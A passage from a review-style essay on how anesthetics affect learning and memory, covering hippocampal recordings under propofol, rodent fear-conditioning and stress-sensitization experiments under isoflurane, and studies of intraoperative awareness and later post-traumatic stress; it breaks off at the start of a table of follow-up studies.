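Firing was also related to the meaning of words the patient had not yet heard. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* presents this as the brain anticipating the story. But neighboring words in natural speech are related, so a response to one word contains some information about the next. When a referee raised this problem, the researchers added a note that their results do not necessarily imply active prediction.

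The referees also asked how the responses compared with those of awake people. The team added recordings of 356 units from ten awake patients who had listened to podcasts, three of whom had also taken part under anesthesia. The results were similar. For example, surprising words affected the firing of 246 of the 375 units under anesthesia and 245 of the 356 in awake patients.

The speech experiment is therefore good evidence that the hippocampus processes language under propofol. It isn't evidence of learning, because it compares responses to different words, not earlier responses with later ones. It also doesn't show that the patients were conscious. Martin Monti, a neuroscientist at UCLA, warns against that conclusion in 虎嗅网's *说谁不爱学习呢？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Propofol disrupts the coordination between brain networks that many researchers think consciousness requires.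 But a BIS of 45 to 60 is only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious, and hippocampal activity can't show whether a patient is conscious, because it looks much the same in both states.

Other recordings suggest that responses to unusual sounds usually shrink as people lose responsiveness. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, played groups of five vowels to epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. Sometimes the last vowel differed from the other four, and sometimes the whole group differed from those the patient had been hearing. Seven patients received dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts mainly on different receptors than propofol does. Their brain responses to an unusual group dropped steeply while they were still responsive. Once they became unresponsive, an unusual last vowel affected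 only the auditory cortex. The team had earlier found the same pattern with propofol.

The Houston result is surprising because the hippocampus lies well outside the auditory cortex. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Nourski and colleagues used electrodes that are much larger than a Neuropixels probe and could miss a weak signal from scattered neurons. But the studies make it harder to assume that the whole brain keeps registering unusual sounds.

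### What the referees disputed

One referee wrote that "the data do not support the strong conclusions put forward" and called the accuracy for odd tones marginal. The authors agreed that the effect was small but replied that what mattered was whether it exceeded chance. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that the hippocampus processes odd tones, especially since 150 units are a tiny sample of its millions of neurons. The authors still found a clear response to odd tones when they reanalyzed the firing rates to account for many units coming from the same patient.

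The classifier results are less certain. In the preprint, the team ran the classification 200 times on the same recordings and tested whether the 200 accuracies differed from chance. Repeated runs on the same data are not independent, so a low *p*-value is weaker evidence than usual that other tones or other patients would give the same result. The most important finding here, the change over ten minutes, came from only two patients.

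Two referees asked whether the depth of anesthesia might have drifted during those ten minutes. If a patient's anesthesia became slightly lighter, the hippocampus might respond more strongly to odd tones without having learned anything. The authors could not check this by plotting the BIS over the session because they did not have the records. They argued that a drift was very unlikely because the recording was short and took place hours after the start of anesthesia, while an anesthetist was trying to keep the depth constant.

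This makes a large drift unlikely. But 45 to 60 was a target range, and a patient could move somewhat within it. Comparing the two halves of each block doesn't solve the problem, because the second halves still come later, on average, than the first. A referee also suggested that the probe might have lost some neurons and gained others, but the study's software found no sign of this.

Two referees objected to the word "learning". One pointed out that a listener could recognize the pattern almost as soon as the first odd tone played, so it was unclear why learning should take ten minutes. The authors answered that expectations often form gradually, but they accepted that their evidence was only suggestive and replaced "learning" with "plasticity" in the title.

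The referee was not satisfied with the new word. Neurons repeatedly exposed to the same sound often respond less to it while still responding to other sounds, which is called stimulus-specific adaptation. This could explain why the classifier got worse at identifying pitch, and the small improvement for odd tones might be unrelated. The authors replied that adaptation is itself a form of plasticity, and they added adaptation to the paper's limitations. The referees accepted the final version.

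The team's use of "plasticity" is correct on a broad definition, but that definition doesn't imply that the brain stored anything for long. If plasticity means a change in the connections between neurons, the team did not observe it directly, because they recorded only electrical activity. They also trained a simulated network of 200 units to tell two tones apart, and it came to distinguish odd tones from common ones too, with a gradual divergence similar to the patients'. This shows that a small circuit could produce the pattern by changing its connections, but not that the patients' brains did so.

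The experiment could not show whether the change outlasted the drug. The surgeons removed the recorded tissue soon afterwards, so the patients woke without the part of the brain where the change had occurred. Any later priming for words from the stories could not have come from those neurons. Patients whose electrodes stay in place for epilepsy monitoring, often for about two weeks, might allow a better test. Researchers could play odd tones while the patient was anesthetized for the implantation, then look for an altered response once the patient was awake.

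### Amnesia without unconsciousness

Katlowitz and colleagues suggest that the anesthetized hippocampus processes sounds but does not consolidate them into lasting memories. One referee objected that they had no evidence about consolidation. Experiments with lighter sedation are more informative on this point, because people can show that they understood a word before they forget it.

Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025), in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, studied 25 healthy volunteers in Cambridge. The volunteers heard words and pressed a button to indicate whether each one referred to something living or non-living, first without propofol and then at a sedative dose. At least 30 minutes after the infusion stopped, they heard old and new words and had to say which they had heard before. The researchers scored their memory as

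*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the proportion of old words that a volunteer correctly recognized, and *F* is the proportion of new words that they wrongly thought they had heard. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A volunteer who says "old" equally often to old and new words has a *d*′ of 0.

The average *d*′ was 1.00 for words heard before sedation and 0.26 for words heard during it. For someone who makes both kinds of error equally often, this is a drop from 69 percent correct to about 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. Yet most volunteers kept answering during sedation. Their average response time rose only from 1.11 to 1.23 seconds, the median volunteer missed 2.5 percent of the words, and the rise in errors was not statistically significant. One volunteer stopped responding altogether. Propofol's effect on memory was 1.60 standard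 deviations, compared with 0.65 for response time and 0.23 for errors.

This is possible because the task and the memory test depend on different processes in the brain. To classify "rabbit", a volunteer has to hear the word, recall that rabbits are alive, and keep the answer in mind long enough to press a button. Ongoing activity in existing connections is enough for that. Recognizing "rabbit" half an hour later requires a change in the brain that persists after the activity has stopped. A drug can interfere with this lasting change at a dose that barely affects classification.

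Drowsiness alone does not explain the amnesia. In earlier experiments described by Lindsay and colleagues, Veselis and colleagues found that propofol and midazolam severely impaired memory at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. Thiopental and dexmedetomidine had only mild effects, and fentanyl had almost none. Lindsay's group takes this to mean that thiopental and dexmedetomidine impair memory mainly by making people less able to take things in, whereas propofol and midazolam disrupt the early stages of consolidation.

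The researchers looked for the cause by scanning the volunteers' brains at rest. During sedation, activity in the hippocampus became less synchronized with activity in the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain involved in memory. After accounting for each volunteer's memory loss, they still found weaker synchronization between the precuneus and some of the hippocampus's inner layers, but not the hippocampus as a whole. They suggest that consolidation depends on communication between the two regions.

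The scans are weaker evidence than the memory scores. Their resolution was 3 millimeters, too coarse to separate thin neighboring layers reliably, and the researchers had designed the experiment for a different analysis. They also acknowledge that the change may reflect a general effect of propofol on brain networks. The researchers tested memory only after the volunteers had recovered, so the results do not show whether the brain never stored the words or lost them before the test.

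An earlier analysis of the same experiment found no detectable priming, so there was no sign of implicit memory of the words either. But the words were neutral, as in the surgical trials, so we can infer little from this result about learning from pain.

### How anesthetics suppress plasticity

Propofol, sevoflurane and etomidate strengthen the action of GABA-A receptors. These receptors are channels that let chloride ions into a neuron when the neurotransmitter GABA binds to them, which usually makes the neuron harder to excite. Kordas reports, for example, that propofol made the inhibitory currents through these receptors larger and longer in slices of mouse thalamus, and that the neurons fired less in response to incoming signals.

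More inhibition also makes it harder for synapses to change. Many synapses in the hippocampus strengthen when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already strongly excited. The excitation unblocks the neuron's NMDA receptors, which let in calcium, and the calcium sets off chemical changes that strengthen the synapse. A neuron under extra inhibition may still fire when a word plays, but it is less likely to become excited enough to unblock these receptors. Ketamine instead blocks the NMDA receptors directly.

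Each GABA-A receptor consists of five subunits, which come in several types. Receptors with the alpha-5 subunit are especially common in the hippocampus. Many of them lie outside the synapses, where they respond to low background levels of GABA and steadily inhibit the neuron. If a low dose of anesthetic strengthens this background inhibition, it could impair memory before it causes unconsciousness. The mice that etomidate sedated without impairing their memory lacked the alpha-5 subunit, which is strong evidence that etomidate needs these receptors to cause amnesia, though other anesthetics may not.

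Since receptors are unevenly distributed, the same dose may suppress plasticity more in some brain regions than in others. Lindsay and colleagues report that within the hippocampus, GABA-A and NMDA receptors are much denser in CA1 and the dentate gyrus than elsewhere. On a larger scale, Kordas describes scans in which propofol weakened links among the frontal and parietal regions and the thalamus but left basic auditory and visual networks relatively intact. In ferrets, isoflurane changed activity more broadly in the prefrontal cortex than in the primary visual cortex.

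Receptor density cannot explain everything, because anesthetics do not increase inhibition everywhere. In the mouse visual cortex, isoflurane reduced GABA signaling but left excitatory signals to the main output neurons relatively intact. Anesthetics may also affect synapses more directly. In *Anesthetics fragment hippocampal network activity, alter spine dynamics, and affect memory consolidation*, Yang, Chini and colleagues (2021) report changes in dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses form. Altered synapses after an operation would therefore not show that the brain had stored an event. Researchers would need a comparison group that had received the same drugs without the event.

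Because of these regional differences, a dose that stops the hippocampus from consolidating an event might still allow learning in the auditory cortex or the amygdala. None of these studies measured plasticity in the amygdala. The best evidence on whether it can learn under anesthesia comes from animal experiments on fear.

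## Fear learning and stress sensitization without a recallable memory

Testing whether patients were primed by words played during anesthesia provides poor evidence about distress. Most of the patients in the review by Linassi and colleagues heard neutral words or stories, so priming shows only that they stored something about what they heard, not whether the operation hurt or frightened them. A patient who shows no priming might still have learned a fear.

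Fear conditioning and stress sensitization are a closer test. Both begin with something painful or threatening and change how an animal or person later reacts to threats. In fear conditioning, signals about a cue, such as a tone, reach the amygdala at about the same time as pain signals, and the connections that carry the cue become stronger. Afterwards, the cue alone can cause freezing, a faster heartbeat and a release of stress hormones. In *Emotion Circuits in the Brain*, LeDoux (2000) describes the amygdala as important for learning, storing and expressing these fears.

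Unlike a conditioned fear, sensitization needs no cue, so it can strengthen the reaction to any new threat. Neither trace proves that the patient suffered, since a brain could in principle store either one while the person felt nothing. But both are traces of harm, unlike a completed word stem on a memory test.

### How the experiment works

Researchers usually study sensitization in rats and mice with a procedure called stress-enhanced fear learning. Hersman, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Cholinergic Signaling Alters Stress-Induced Sensitization of Hippocampal Contextual Learning*, followed these steps:

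1. On day 1, a rat spends 90 minutes in a box and receives 15 foot shocks at unpredictable times. Each lasts one second at a current of 1 milliampere. Control rats spend the same time in the box without shocks.
2. On day 2, every rat goes back to the box for five minutes without shocks. The researchers measure how much of the time it freezes, meaning that it stays motionless except for breathing. This tests its memory of the place.
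3. On day 3, every rat goes into a new box with a different shape, floor, smell and lighting. After three minutes, it receives a single shock.
4. On day 4, every rat returns to the new box for eight minutes without shocks, and the researchers measure freezing again.

All the rats have had the same experience in the new box, so a difference on day 4 must come from what happened on day 1. Control rats freeze little after one shock, and rats that had the 15 shocks freeze much more.

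Researchers measure how much the shocked rats freeze in the new box before the single shock, to check whether they are afraid of all boxes. According to *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning and Learned Helplessness*, Fanselow and Bolles first noticed the effect in 1979, and their rats froze less than 2 percent of the time before the single shock. The rats weren't already afraid of the new box, but they learned more fear from the same shock. The effect was smaller when a tone had warned them of each of the 15 earlier shocks.

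Sensitization can last at least 90 days in rats. In *Whole-brain cFos mapping reveals the paraventricular thalamus as a key node for stress-enhanced fear learning*, ten shocks made mice learn fear more strongly 30 days later. Severe stress can also make animals react more fearfully to a new tone that has never accompanied a shock. In *Paraventricular Thalamus Hyperactivity Mediates Stress-Induced Sensitization of Unlearned Fear but Not Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning*, researchers traced this reaction to overactivity in a part of the thalamus, but that overactivity did not account for the enhanced learning. The two effects therefore seem to be separate, and an animal could show one without the other.

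### Rats that forgot where it happened

Rats younger than about three weeks remember places badly because the hippocampus is still immature, but they can learn to fear a particular sound or smell. Poulos, Reger and colleagues (2014), in *Amnesia for early life stress*, used this to separate sensitization from memory of the original event. They gave 15 shocks to 19-day-old male rats, put others in the same box without shocks, and waited about two months until the rats were adults.

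In the first group, nine rats shocked in infancy and seven unshocked rats returned to the original box. The shocked rats showed little or no fear of it, although the same procedure normally gives adult rats a lifelong fear of the place. All the rats then received one shock in a new box. The next day, those shocked in infancy froze significantly more than the others (*p* = 0.021). They were no more sensitive to the single shock, so greater pain does not explain the difference.

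The researchers reversed the order for a second group of six rats shocked in infancy and six controls, giving the single shock before the test in the original box. The rats shocked in infancy again learned more fear from the single shock (*p* = 0.001), but this time they also froze more than the controls in the original box. Poulos and colleagues attribute this freezing to fear spreading from the recent shock, because the rats froze about as much there as the first group had in an unfamiliar third box. That explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing small groups tested in different boxes.

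Other adult rats showed wider effects of the early shocks:

- **Anxiety:** Six shocked rats spent less time than six controls on the exposed arms of a raised maze, which anxious rats tend to avoid.
- **Stress hormones:** The researchers measured corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, in 41 shocked and 40 unshocked rats, using separate animals at each of six times of day. Shocked rats had higher levels overall, with peaks in the afternoon and around midnight instead of a single peak just before the lights went off.
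- **Receptors in the amygdala:** Ten shocked rats had more receptors for corticosterone there than 12 controls. They also seemed to have fewer receptors for neuropeptide Y, a molecule that dampens fear.

The receptor findings are weaker than the *p*-values in the accepted manuscript suggest. The manuscript reports *p* = 0.007 for the increase in corticosterone receptors and *p* = 0.053 for the decrease in neuropeptide Y receptors, but the test statistics beside them correspond to about 0.03 and 0.19. The increase is still significant, but there is no real evidence of the decrease.

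The rats also may not have forgotten everything. The original box had smelled of a cleaning product, and the researchers later let seven shocked and seven unshocked rats choose between a compartment with that smell, one with the smell of fresh bedding and one with no added smell. The shocked rats avoided the cleaning product on only the third of four trials, and Poulos and colleagues call the aversion weak. They suggest that the amygdala had linked the smell directly with the shocks, without a memory of the whole place. If so, the rats had kept a conditioned dislike of the smell after forgetting the place, much like a patient who recalls nothing of an operation but dislikes the smell of a hospital.

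The experiment is harder to apply to anesthesia. The young rats were awake and reacted normally to the shocks. They forgot the place because one memory system was immature, whereas an anesthetic can affect the hippocampus, the amygdala and pain pathways at once. Severe stress may also have unusual effects on a developing brain. Rats shocked at 8 to 12 days old show the opposite result as adults, with weaker fear learning and a less active amygdala.

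Memory of an early threat may still matter, even if sensitization doesn't require it. *Heightened Fear Memory Retention During Infancy* reports that rats that retained a fear memory better in infancy were more fearful as adults. This is only a correlation, and naturally fearful rats might both remember threats better and react to them more strongly.

### Amnesia in adult rats

Two experiments with adult rats avoid the problem of brain development. Rau, DeCola and Fanselow gave rats AP-5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, before the 15 shocks. According to Poulos and colleagues, the drug prevented the rats from remembering the shocks but did not prevent sensitization. This is closer to the case of an adult patient whose memory fails because of a drug, although the rats were not anesthetized.

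Hersman and colleagues got a more complicated result with scopolamine, which blocks one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. They infused it into the hippocampus of rats an hour before the shocks. Rats given an inactive fluid froze about 85 percent of the time when they returned to the original box, and the scopolamine rats froze far less. When the rats later received one shock in a new box, the scopolamine rats also became less afraid of that box than the others did. So the drug reduced both the memory and the sensitization in this experiment.

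When the researchers paired a tone with a shock once, instead of giving a single shock in a new box, the scopolamine rats feared the tone as much as other sensitized rats did. Hersman and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus must work normally during the trauma for rats to become sensitized to new places, but that this isn't necessary for sensitization to new sounds. A drug that acted mainly on the hippocampus might therefore remove the recollection and some of the sensitization, but leave the person more prone to learn to fear particular sounds.

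### Isoflurane during the shocks

Rau and colleagues tested whether an anesthetic can prevent sensitization (*Isoflurane suppresses stress-enhanced fear learning in a rodent model of post-traumatic stress disorder*, 2009). Rats breathed different concentrations of isoflurane during a series of 15 shocks and later received a single shock elsewhere, without the drug. Rats that had breathed no isoflurane or 0.2 percent became sensitized, but concentrations of 0.4 percent or more prevented sensitization.

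To compare these doses with surgical ones, we need the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC. This is the concentration in the lungs at which half of a group no longer move in response to a painful stimulus. Surgery usually requires something near 1 MAC, and less if the patient also receives opioids. For isoflurane in rats, 1 MAC is about 1.49 percent, so 0.4 percent is

0.4 / 1.49 ≈ 0.27 MAC

or a little over a quarter of a typical surgical dose. The same calculation gives the other values in the table:

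| Isoflurane during the shocks | Fraction of MAC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 0.13 | Rats became sensitized |
| 0.4 percent | 0.27 | No sensitization |
| About 0.6 percent | 0.40 | No sensitization, even after 90 days |
| At most about 1.0 percent | 0.67 | No sensitization after shocks three times as strong |

The threshold for ordinary shocks was therefore between 0.13 and 0.27 MAC. Stronger shocks required more anesthetic, which matters because an operation may be more painful than brief foot shocks. Nitrous oxide also prevented sensitization at a similar fraction of its own MAC, so the protection isn't specific to isoflurane. Du, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that six hours of sevoflurane also reduced the effect in mice, in *Long-term sevoflurane exposure relieves stress-enhanced fear learning and anxiety in PTSD mice*.

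Isoflurane made no difference when the rats breathed it after the shocks, so it had to be present during them to have an effect. There are two main explanations. The drug may have made the shocks less painful, since isoflurane dulls pain in rats even at 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Or the rats may have felt the shocks, but the drug stopped their brains from storing the effects.

The AP-5 experiment slightly favors the first explanation. AP-5 blocks NMDA receptors and impairs memory, but it did not prevent sensitization. Nitrous oxide also blocks NMDA receptors, but it relieves pain as well, and it did prevent sensitization. This evidence is weak because the drugs differ in other ways too. If the first explanation is right, the rats that escaped sensitization suffered less, but if the second is right, they may have suffered fully and kept no trace of it.

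### Fears that isoflurane prevents but doesn't erase

An anesthetist who realizes that a patient is awake will deepen the anesthetic, and it would be useful if this also erased what the patient had just learned. Dutton and colleagues (2002) tested this on 264 rats in *Isoflurane Causes Anterograde but Not Retrograde Amnesia for Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*. The rats breathed a steady concentration of isoflurane for about half an hour, then received either one or three shocks. For some rats, a 30-second tone began before each shock and ended with it. The others heard no tone, so they could learn to fear only the box they were in.

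Right after training, the researchers either stopped the isoflurane, kept it constant or raised it rapidly to 1 MAC for an hour. The next day, they measured how much the rats froze on hearing the tone or returning to the box.

Rats given more isoflurane during training showed less fear the next day. Raising the dose after training made no significant difference, even when the concentration reached 1 MAC within about 40 seconds of a single shock. The difference came closest to significance in rats that had received one shock in the box at 0.12 MAC (*p* = 0.06), but when the researchers doubled the size of those groups, the *p*-value rose to 0.09. In another test, rats were trained with the tone without anesthetic and then spent five hours at 1 MAC. The next day they froze 59 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for rats given no isoflurane, but the difference was not significant.

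Earlier researchers had erased recent learning in rodents with ether and halothane, but mostly in tasks where the animal learns to act to avoid a shock. Dutton and colleagues suggest that this avoidance learning and fear conditioning may depend on different brain processes, although other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. A patient who cannot move cannot avoid the pain, so fear conditioning is probably the better comparison. If the fear conditioning results hold for people, deepening the anesthetic protects a patient from what happens next but does not erase a fear they have already learned.

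Other drugs given after a frightening event may also affect its memory, sometimes harmfully. In *From Bench to Bedside*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which propofol strengthened rats' memory of shocks and dexmedetomidine weakened it. In another study they describe, the benzodiazepine alprazolam made rodents more vulnerable to later stress when given immediately after they smelled a predator. Diazepam reduced the lasting effects of shocks in a different experiment, so the harm may depend on the drug, the dose or the timing.

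Dutton and colleagues also found that fear of a tone was harder to suppress than fear of a place. Rats trained with three tones and shocks at 0.50 MAC still learned some fear of the tone, although less than unanesthetized rats did. That concentration is almost twice the one at which Rau and colleagues prevented ordinary shocks from causing sensitization. This does not show that conditioning always survives at higher doses than sensitization, because Dutton and colleagues gave the anesthetized rats stronger shocks of 3 milliamperes, and stronger shocks also raised the dose needed to prevent sensitization. Still, a drug that prevents one of these effects may not prevent the other.

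A test the next day might also miss a memory that the animal can't yet express. Yang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Calcineurin/P-ERK/Egr-1 Pathway is Involved in Fear Memory Impairment*, gave mice an hour of isoflurane, let them recover for an hour and then taught them to fear a tone and a place. Two days later, the mice froze less than mice that had breathed only air. A separate isoflurane group tested after seven days froze as much as its controls. The researchers concluded that isoflurane had temporarily interfered with the expression of the memory.

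This is unlikely to explain the main results in rats. In Dutton and colleagues' experiment, an hour at 1 MAC after training did not reduce freezing the next day, so the after-effects of isoflurane were not hiding the fear. Rau and colleagues also saw protection against sensitization when they waited 90 days before the single shock. Still, the mouse experiment is a reason not to treat one early test as proof that no fear memory exists.

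### Learning at deeper levels of anesthesia

In 1984, Weinberger, Gold and Sternberg reported that anesthetized rats could learn a conditioned fear if they received epinephrine (adrenaline). The body releases this hormone under stress, including during surgery. Little of it enters the brain, but it can act through nerves that increase the release of noradrenaline in the amygdala, which strengthens memories of emotional events. If the finding applied to patients, the epinephrine released during a painful operation might allow them to learn fear while anesthetized.

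Later results have been mixed. In *Epinephrine Enhanced Fear Conditioning under Pentobarbital or Dexmedetomidine Anesthesia in Rats*, Chen, Chao and colleagues trained rats under anesthesia and tested them awake. In rats trained under pentobarbital, epinephrine did not increase freezing, but it sped up relearning of the fear and increased another sign of fear, the startle in response to the cue. Under dexmedetomidine, rats that received weak shocks remembered poorly unless they also received epinephrine. Stronger shocks produced a better memory, which epinephrine did not improve.

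Chen and colleagues also trained rats to avoid a place. Epinephrine helped the rats learn this only if they had explored the apparatus while awake, before receiving shocks under anesthesia. Under anesthesia, it may be easier to associate a threat with something familiar than to learn about a new place. Surgical patients usually see the operating room before losing consciousness, so they might often meet this condition, but nobody has tested this in people.

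These results may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. A researcher who measured only freezing would have concluded that epinephrine had no effect under pentobarbital, and missed the effects on relearning and startle. Failure to find learning with one test is therefore weak evidence that none took place. But using several tests makes a chance positive result more likely, so it would help if other laboratories repeated the experiments with the same measures.

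The most direct evidence from primates comes from *Neurons in the Nonhuman Primate Amygdala and Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Samuel, Kahana and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave two macaques various doses of ketamine or midazolam, then played a tone followed by an unpleasant smell 12 times. A monkey that expects the smell breathes differently when it hears the tone, so they could measure learning without asking it to do anything. At the higher doses, the monkeys averaged 4.4 on a five-point sedation scale, where 4 means a sluggish response to a loud noise or a tap on the forehead and 5 means no response.

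At least 45 minutes after the injection, when the monkeys were alert again, the researchers played the tone without the smell. The monkeys showed signs of memory in 26 of 59 drugged sessions (44 percent), with both drugs and at every dose. The percentage was the same after injections of salt water. The researchers also recorded single neurons in the amygdala and in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that helps regulate fear. Neurons in both areas responded more strongly during training in the sessions that later produced a memory. In the amygdala, stronger responses during training were also weakly correlated (0.22) with a stronger change in breathing afterwards.

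The finding that monkeys learned as often with drugs as without them is limited evidence because there were only nine sessions with saline. The monkeys learned in four of them, so the true rate for undrugged monkeys could be anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they had too little data to compare the drugs and doses properly.

It is also unclear what the monkeys stored. No session presented the tones and smells at unrelated times, so a monkey might have reacted to the tone because the smell had made it generally irritable. The test could begin less than half an hour after the roughly 17-minute training ended, so the experiment doesn't show that the memory lasted until the next day. Each monkey took part in dozens of sessions, which may have made it easier to learn about another tone. Still, the recordings are good evidence that a heavily sedated primate's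 amygdala can respond to an unpleasant event and change its response to a cue. The smell was unpleasant but not traumatic, and the monkeys did not receive propofol or an inhaled anesthetic.

### People who learn a threat and cannot recollect it

The human evidence comes mainly from people with brain damage. In 1995, Bechara and colleagues showed three patients colored slides and played them tones, some of which came before a startlingly loud horn. To see whether the patients' bodies reacted to these signals, they measured skin conductance, which rises with even slight sweating. Afterwards, they asked the patients which signals had come before the horn.

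A patient with damage to both hippocampi sweated in response to the warning signals but could not say which signals they were. A patient with damage to both amygdalae could name the signals but showed no conditioned skin response, and a third patient, with damage to the hippocampi and amygdalae, showed neither kind of learning. The opposite results in the first two patients are strong evidence that learning a threat and remembering the facts about it depend on different systems. But each pattern came from a single patient, and everyone was awake during testing.

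The two kinds of memory can also differ in healthy people. In *Implicit and explicit systems differently predict possible dangers*, volunteers learned that one of two tones came before a painful stimulus. They later tended to mistake a similar new tone for the one paired with pain, but their skin responses did not show the same error. Even without amnesia, then, people's reports about a threat are an imperfect guide to the physical responses they have learned.

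Evidence from sedated people is more limited. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pryor and colleagues scanned volunteers viewing emotional material under a sedative dose of propofol. People normally remember emotional material better than neutral material. Propofol removed this advantage and reduced the hippocampus's response, but the amygdala still responded. Li and colleagues suggest that the fear system may remain intact when a patient's memory for events is poor.

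That hypothesis is reasonable, but amygdala activity alone doesn't show that the volunteers learned a fear. They would need to react to particular cues, as Bechara and colleagues' patient with hippocampal damage did, and to do so after the propofol had worn off. A better test would pair some sounds with pain during sedation and measure skin responses to those sounds the next day, in people who don't recognize them.

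### Why light anesthesia is the main concern

Rats can become sensitized without a memory of where the original shocks happened, so a patient's failure to recall an operation does not rule out a lasting emotional effect. However, sufficient doses of isoflurane and nitrous oxide also prevented sensitization, and these doses were below those normally used for surgery. The risk should therefore be greatest when a patient has received enough of a drug to prevent recall but too little to prevent the emotional effect.

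For isoflurane and ordinary foot shocks, that range seems narrow. Rats still became sensitized at 0.13 MAC but not at 0.27 MAC. Inhaled anesthetics generally start to inhibit learning in rats at around 0.3 MAC, according to *Relative amnesic potency of five inhalational anesthetics follows the Meyer-Overton rule* (2004). However, Dutton and colleagues saw weaker fear of a place at 0.12 MAC. People typically stop responding to spoken commands at about a third of MAC, so many patients at these doses could still respond if they weren't paralyzed.

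More severe pain probably widens the range of doses at which fear learning can occur without a recallable memory. With shocks three times as strong, rats needed up to 0.67 MAC to prevent fear learning, and a patient at half of MAC is unlikely to remember much. Nobody knows how a surgical incision compares with these shocks, so 0.67 MAC is not a safe limit for patients. But the rat result does suggest that a failure in the anesthetic supply, or a dose kept low because the patient is very ill, is more worrying than a steady dose near 1 MAC.

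Low doses of some anesthetics may strengthen aversive learning. Rats that breathed low-dose sevoflurane while learning to avoid a shock remembered it better the next day than rats trained in air. Damage to the basolateral amygdala eliminated this improvement. Isoflurane and desflurane did not improve memory, so a safe fraction of MAC for one anesthetic may not be safe for another. The dose of propofol needed to prevent sensitization is unknown, and matching propofol to isoflurane by how sedated the patient looks would not establish it.

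## Post-traumatic stress after remembered awareness

Most of the human evidence on lasting harm comes from awareness with recall, because researchers can only follow up patients they can identify as having been conscious during surgery. These patients can describe their distress at the time, and researchers can compare it with their condition months or years later.

### How often patients remember being awake

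The measured rate of awareness depends heavily on whether patients are asked about it. The British audit NAP5 relied on patients to report awareness without prompting from an interviewer. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists, reviewers examined 300 reports in full and accepted 141 as certain, probable or possible awareness during general anesthesia. The main results paper, *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014), gives a rate of 1 in 19,600, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 in 16,700 to 1 in 23,450.

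When researchers interview every patient, they usually find about 1 case of awareness in 1,000. Most use a version of the Brice interview, which asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, and anything in between. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness due to errors* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists NAP5 as covering 2.77 million anesthetics. At 1 in 1,000, there would have been about 2,800 cases, roughly 20 times the number the NAP5 reviewers accepted.

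Part of the gap exists because patients don't volunteer what they remember. Some are unconcerned, and one patient in the audit had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Even a general question may not prompt them to mention it. Pandit and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked patients the day after surgery whether they had any problems with the anesthetic, and only 1 in 6,279 mentioned awareness. The interviews may also exaggerate the rate, since nobody knows whether repeated questioning creates some false memories.

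The gap between the audit's rate and the rates found by interview varies between settings. For cesarean sections, the audit's rate was about 1 in 670. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* (Guo, Cheng and Yi, 2026) describes a later English study that questioned women repeatedly over 30 days and found a rate of 1 in 212, which is about three times the audit's rate rather than 20 times. Interviews can also produce low rates, as in an American quality-control program that asked 177,468 patients Brice questions and found only 1 case in 14,705.

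Guo and colleagues also show that an absence of spontaneous reports can be weak evidence that no awareness occurred. In a 2025 trial of 19,768 heart surgery patients, nobody spontaneously reported awareness. At interview-based rates for heart surgery, 80 to 300 cases would be expected in a group that size, compared with one at the audit's overall rate.

In the newest large trial, *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery*, Jhanji, Booth and colleagues (2026) had hospitals interview patients aged 50 or over on days 3 and 30 after major operations. They report two certain or probable cases among about 2,500 patients, or 1 in 1,250, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 350 to 1 in 10,000. About 94 percent of the patients received a neuromuscular blocker, and the audit's rate for such patients, 1 in 8,200, falls just inside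 that range, so this trial alone can't show that interviews find more cases.

All of these methods count memories, so a drug that blocks memory could lower the measured rate of awareness without making anyone less conscious. Anesthetists have long given benzodiazepines partly because they block memory. In a meta-analysis of 34 randomized trials, awareness was about a quarter as common among patients who received a benzodiazepine (relative risk 0.26), but the evidence was rated as very low certainty, and only two trials used a structured interview. Guo and colleagues point out that benzodiazepines do not relieve pain, so a patient could have a distressing experience and be unable to report it.

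### Five follow-up studies

The main follow-up studies recruited their patients in very different ways. In *Awareness under anesthesia and the development of posttraumatic stress disorder*, Osterman, Hopper and colleagues (2001) assessed people who reported having been awake during an operation, on average almost 18 years earlier. Samuelsson and colleagues (2007) asked 2,681 consecutive patients awaiting surgery whether they had been aware during a previous operation. Ninety-eight thought they had. The team interviewed 79 of them by telephone and rejected 33 accounts, four because the patient had received only regional anesthesia, which left 46 patients.

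Two other teams drew patients from trials of ways to prevent awareness, which had already identified the patients who were aware. Leslie, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-aware trial*, tried to trace 13 people with confirmed awareness from a trial of BIS monitoring in high-risk patients. They matched each survivor with four patients of the same sex and similar age who had the same type of surgery at the same hospital around the same time. Whitlock, Rodebaugh and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological Sequelae of Surgery in a Prospective Cohort of Patients*, similarly sought 68 patients with definite or possible awareness from three North American trials, and 418 matched patients who had denied any awareness.

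Laukkala, Ranta and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Outcomes after Intraoperative Awareness with Recall*, assessed nine patients a median of 17 years after a documented episode of awareness, along with nine matched patients.

| Study | Aware patients assessed | Measure | Result in aware patients | Result in comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterman and colleagues | 16 people who reported past awareness | Diagnostic interview | 9 had PTSD (56%) | 0 of 10 had PTSD |
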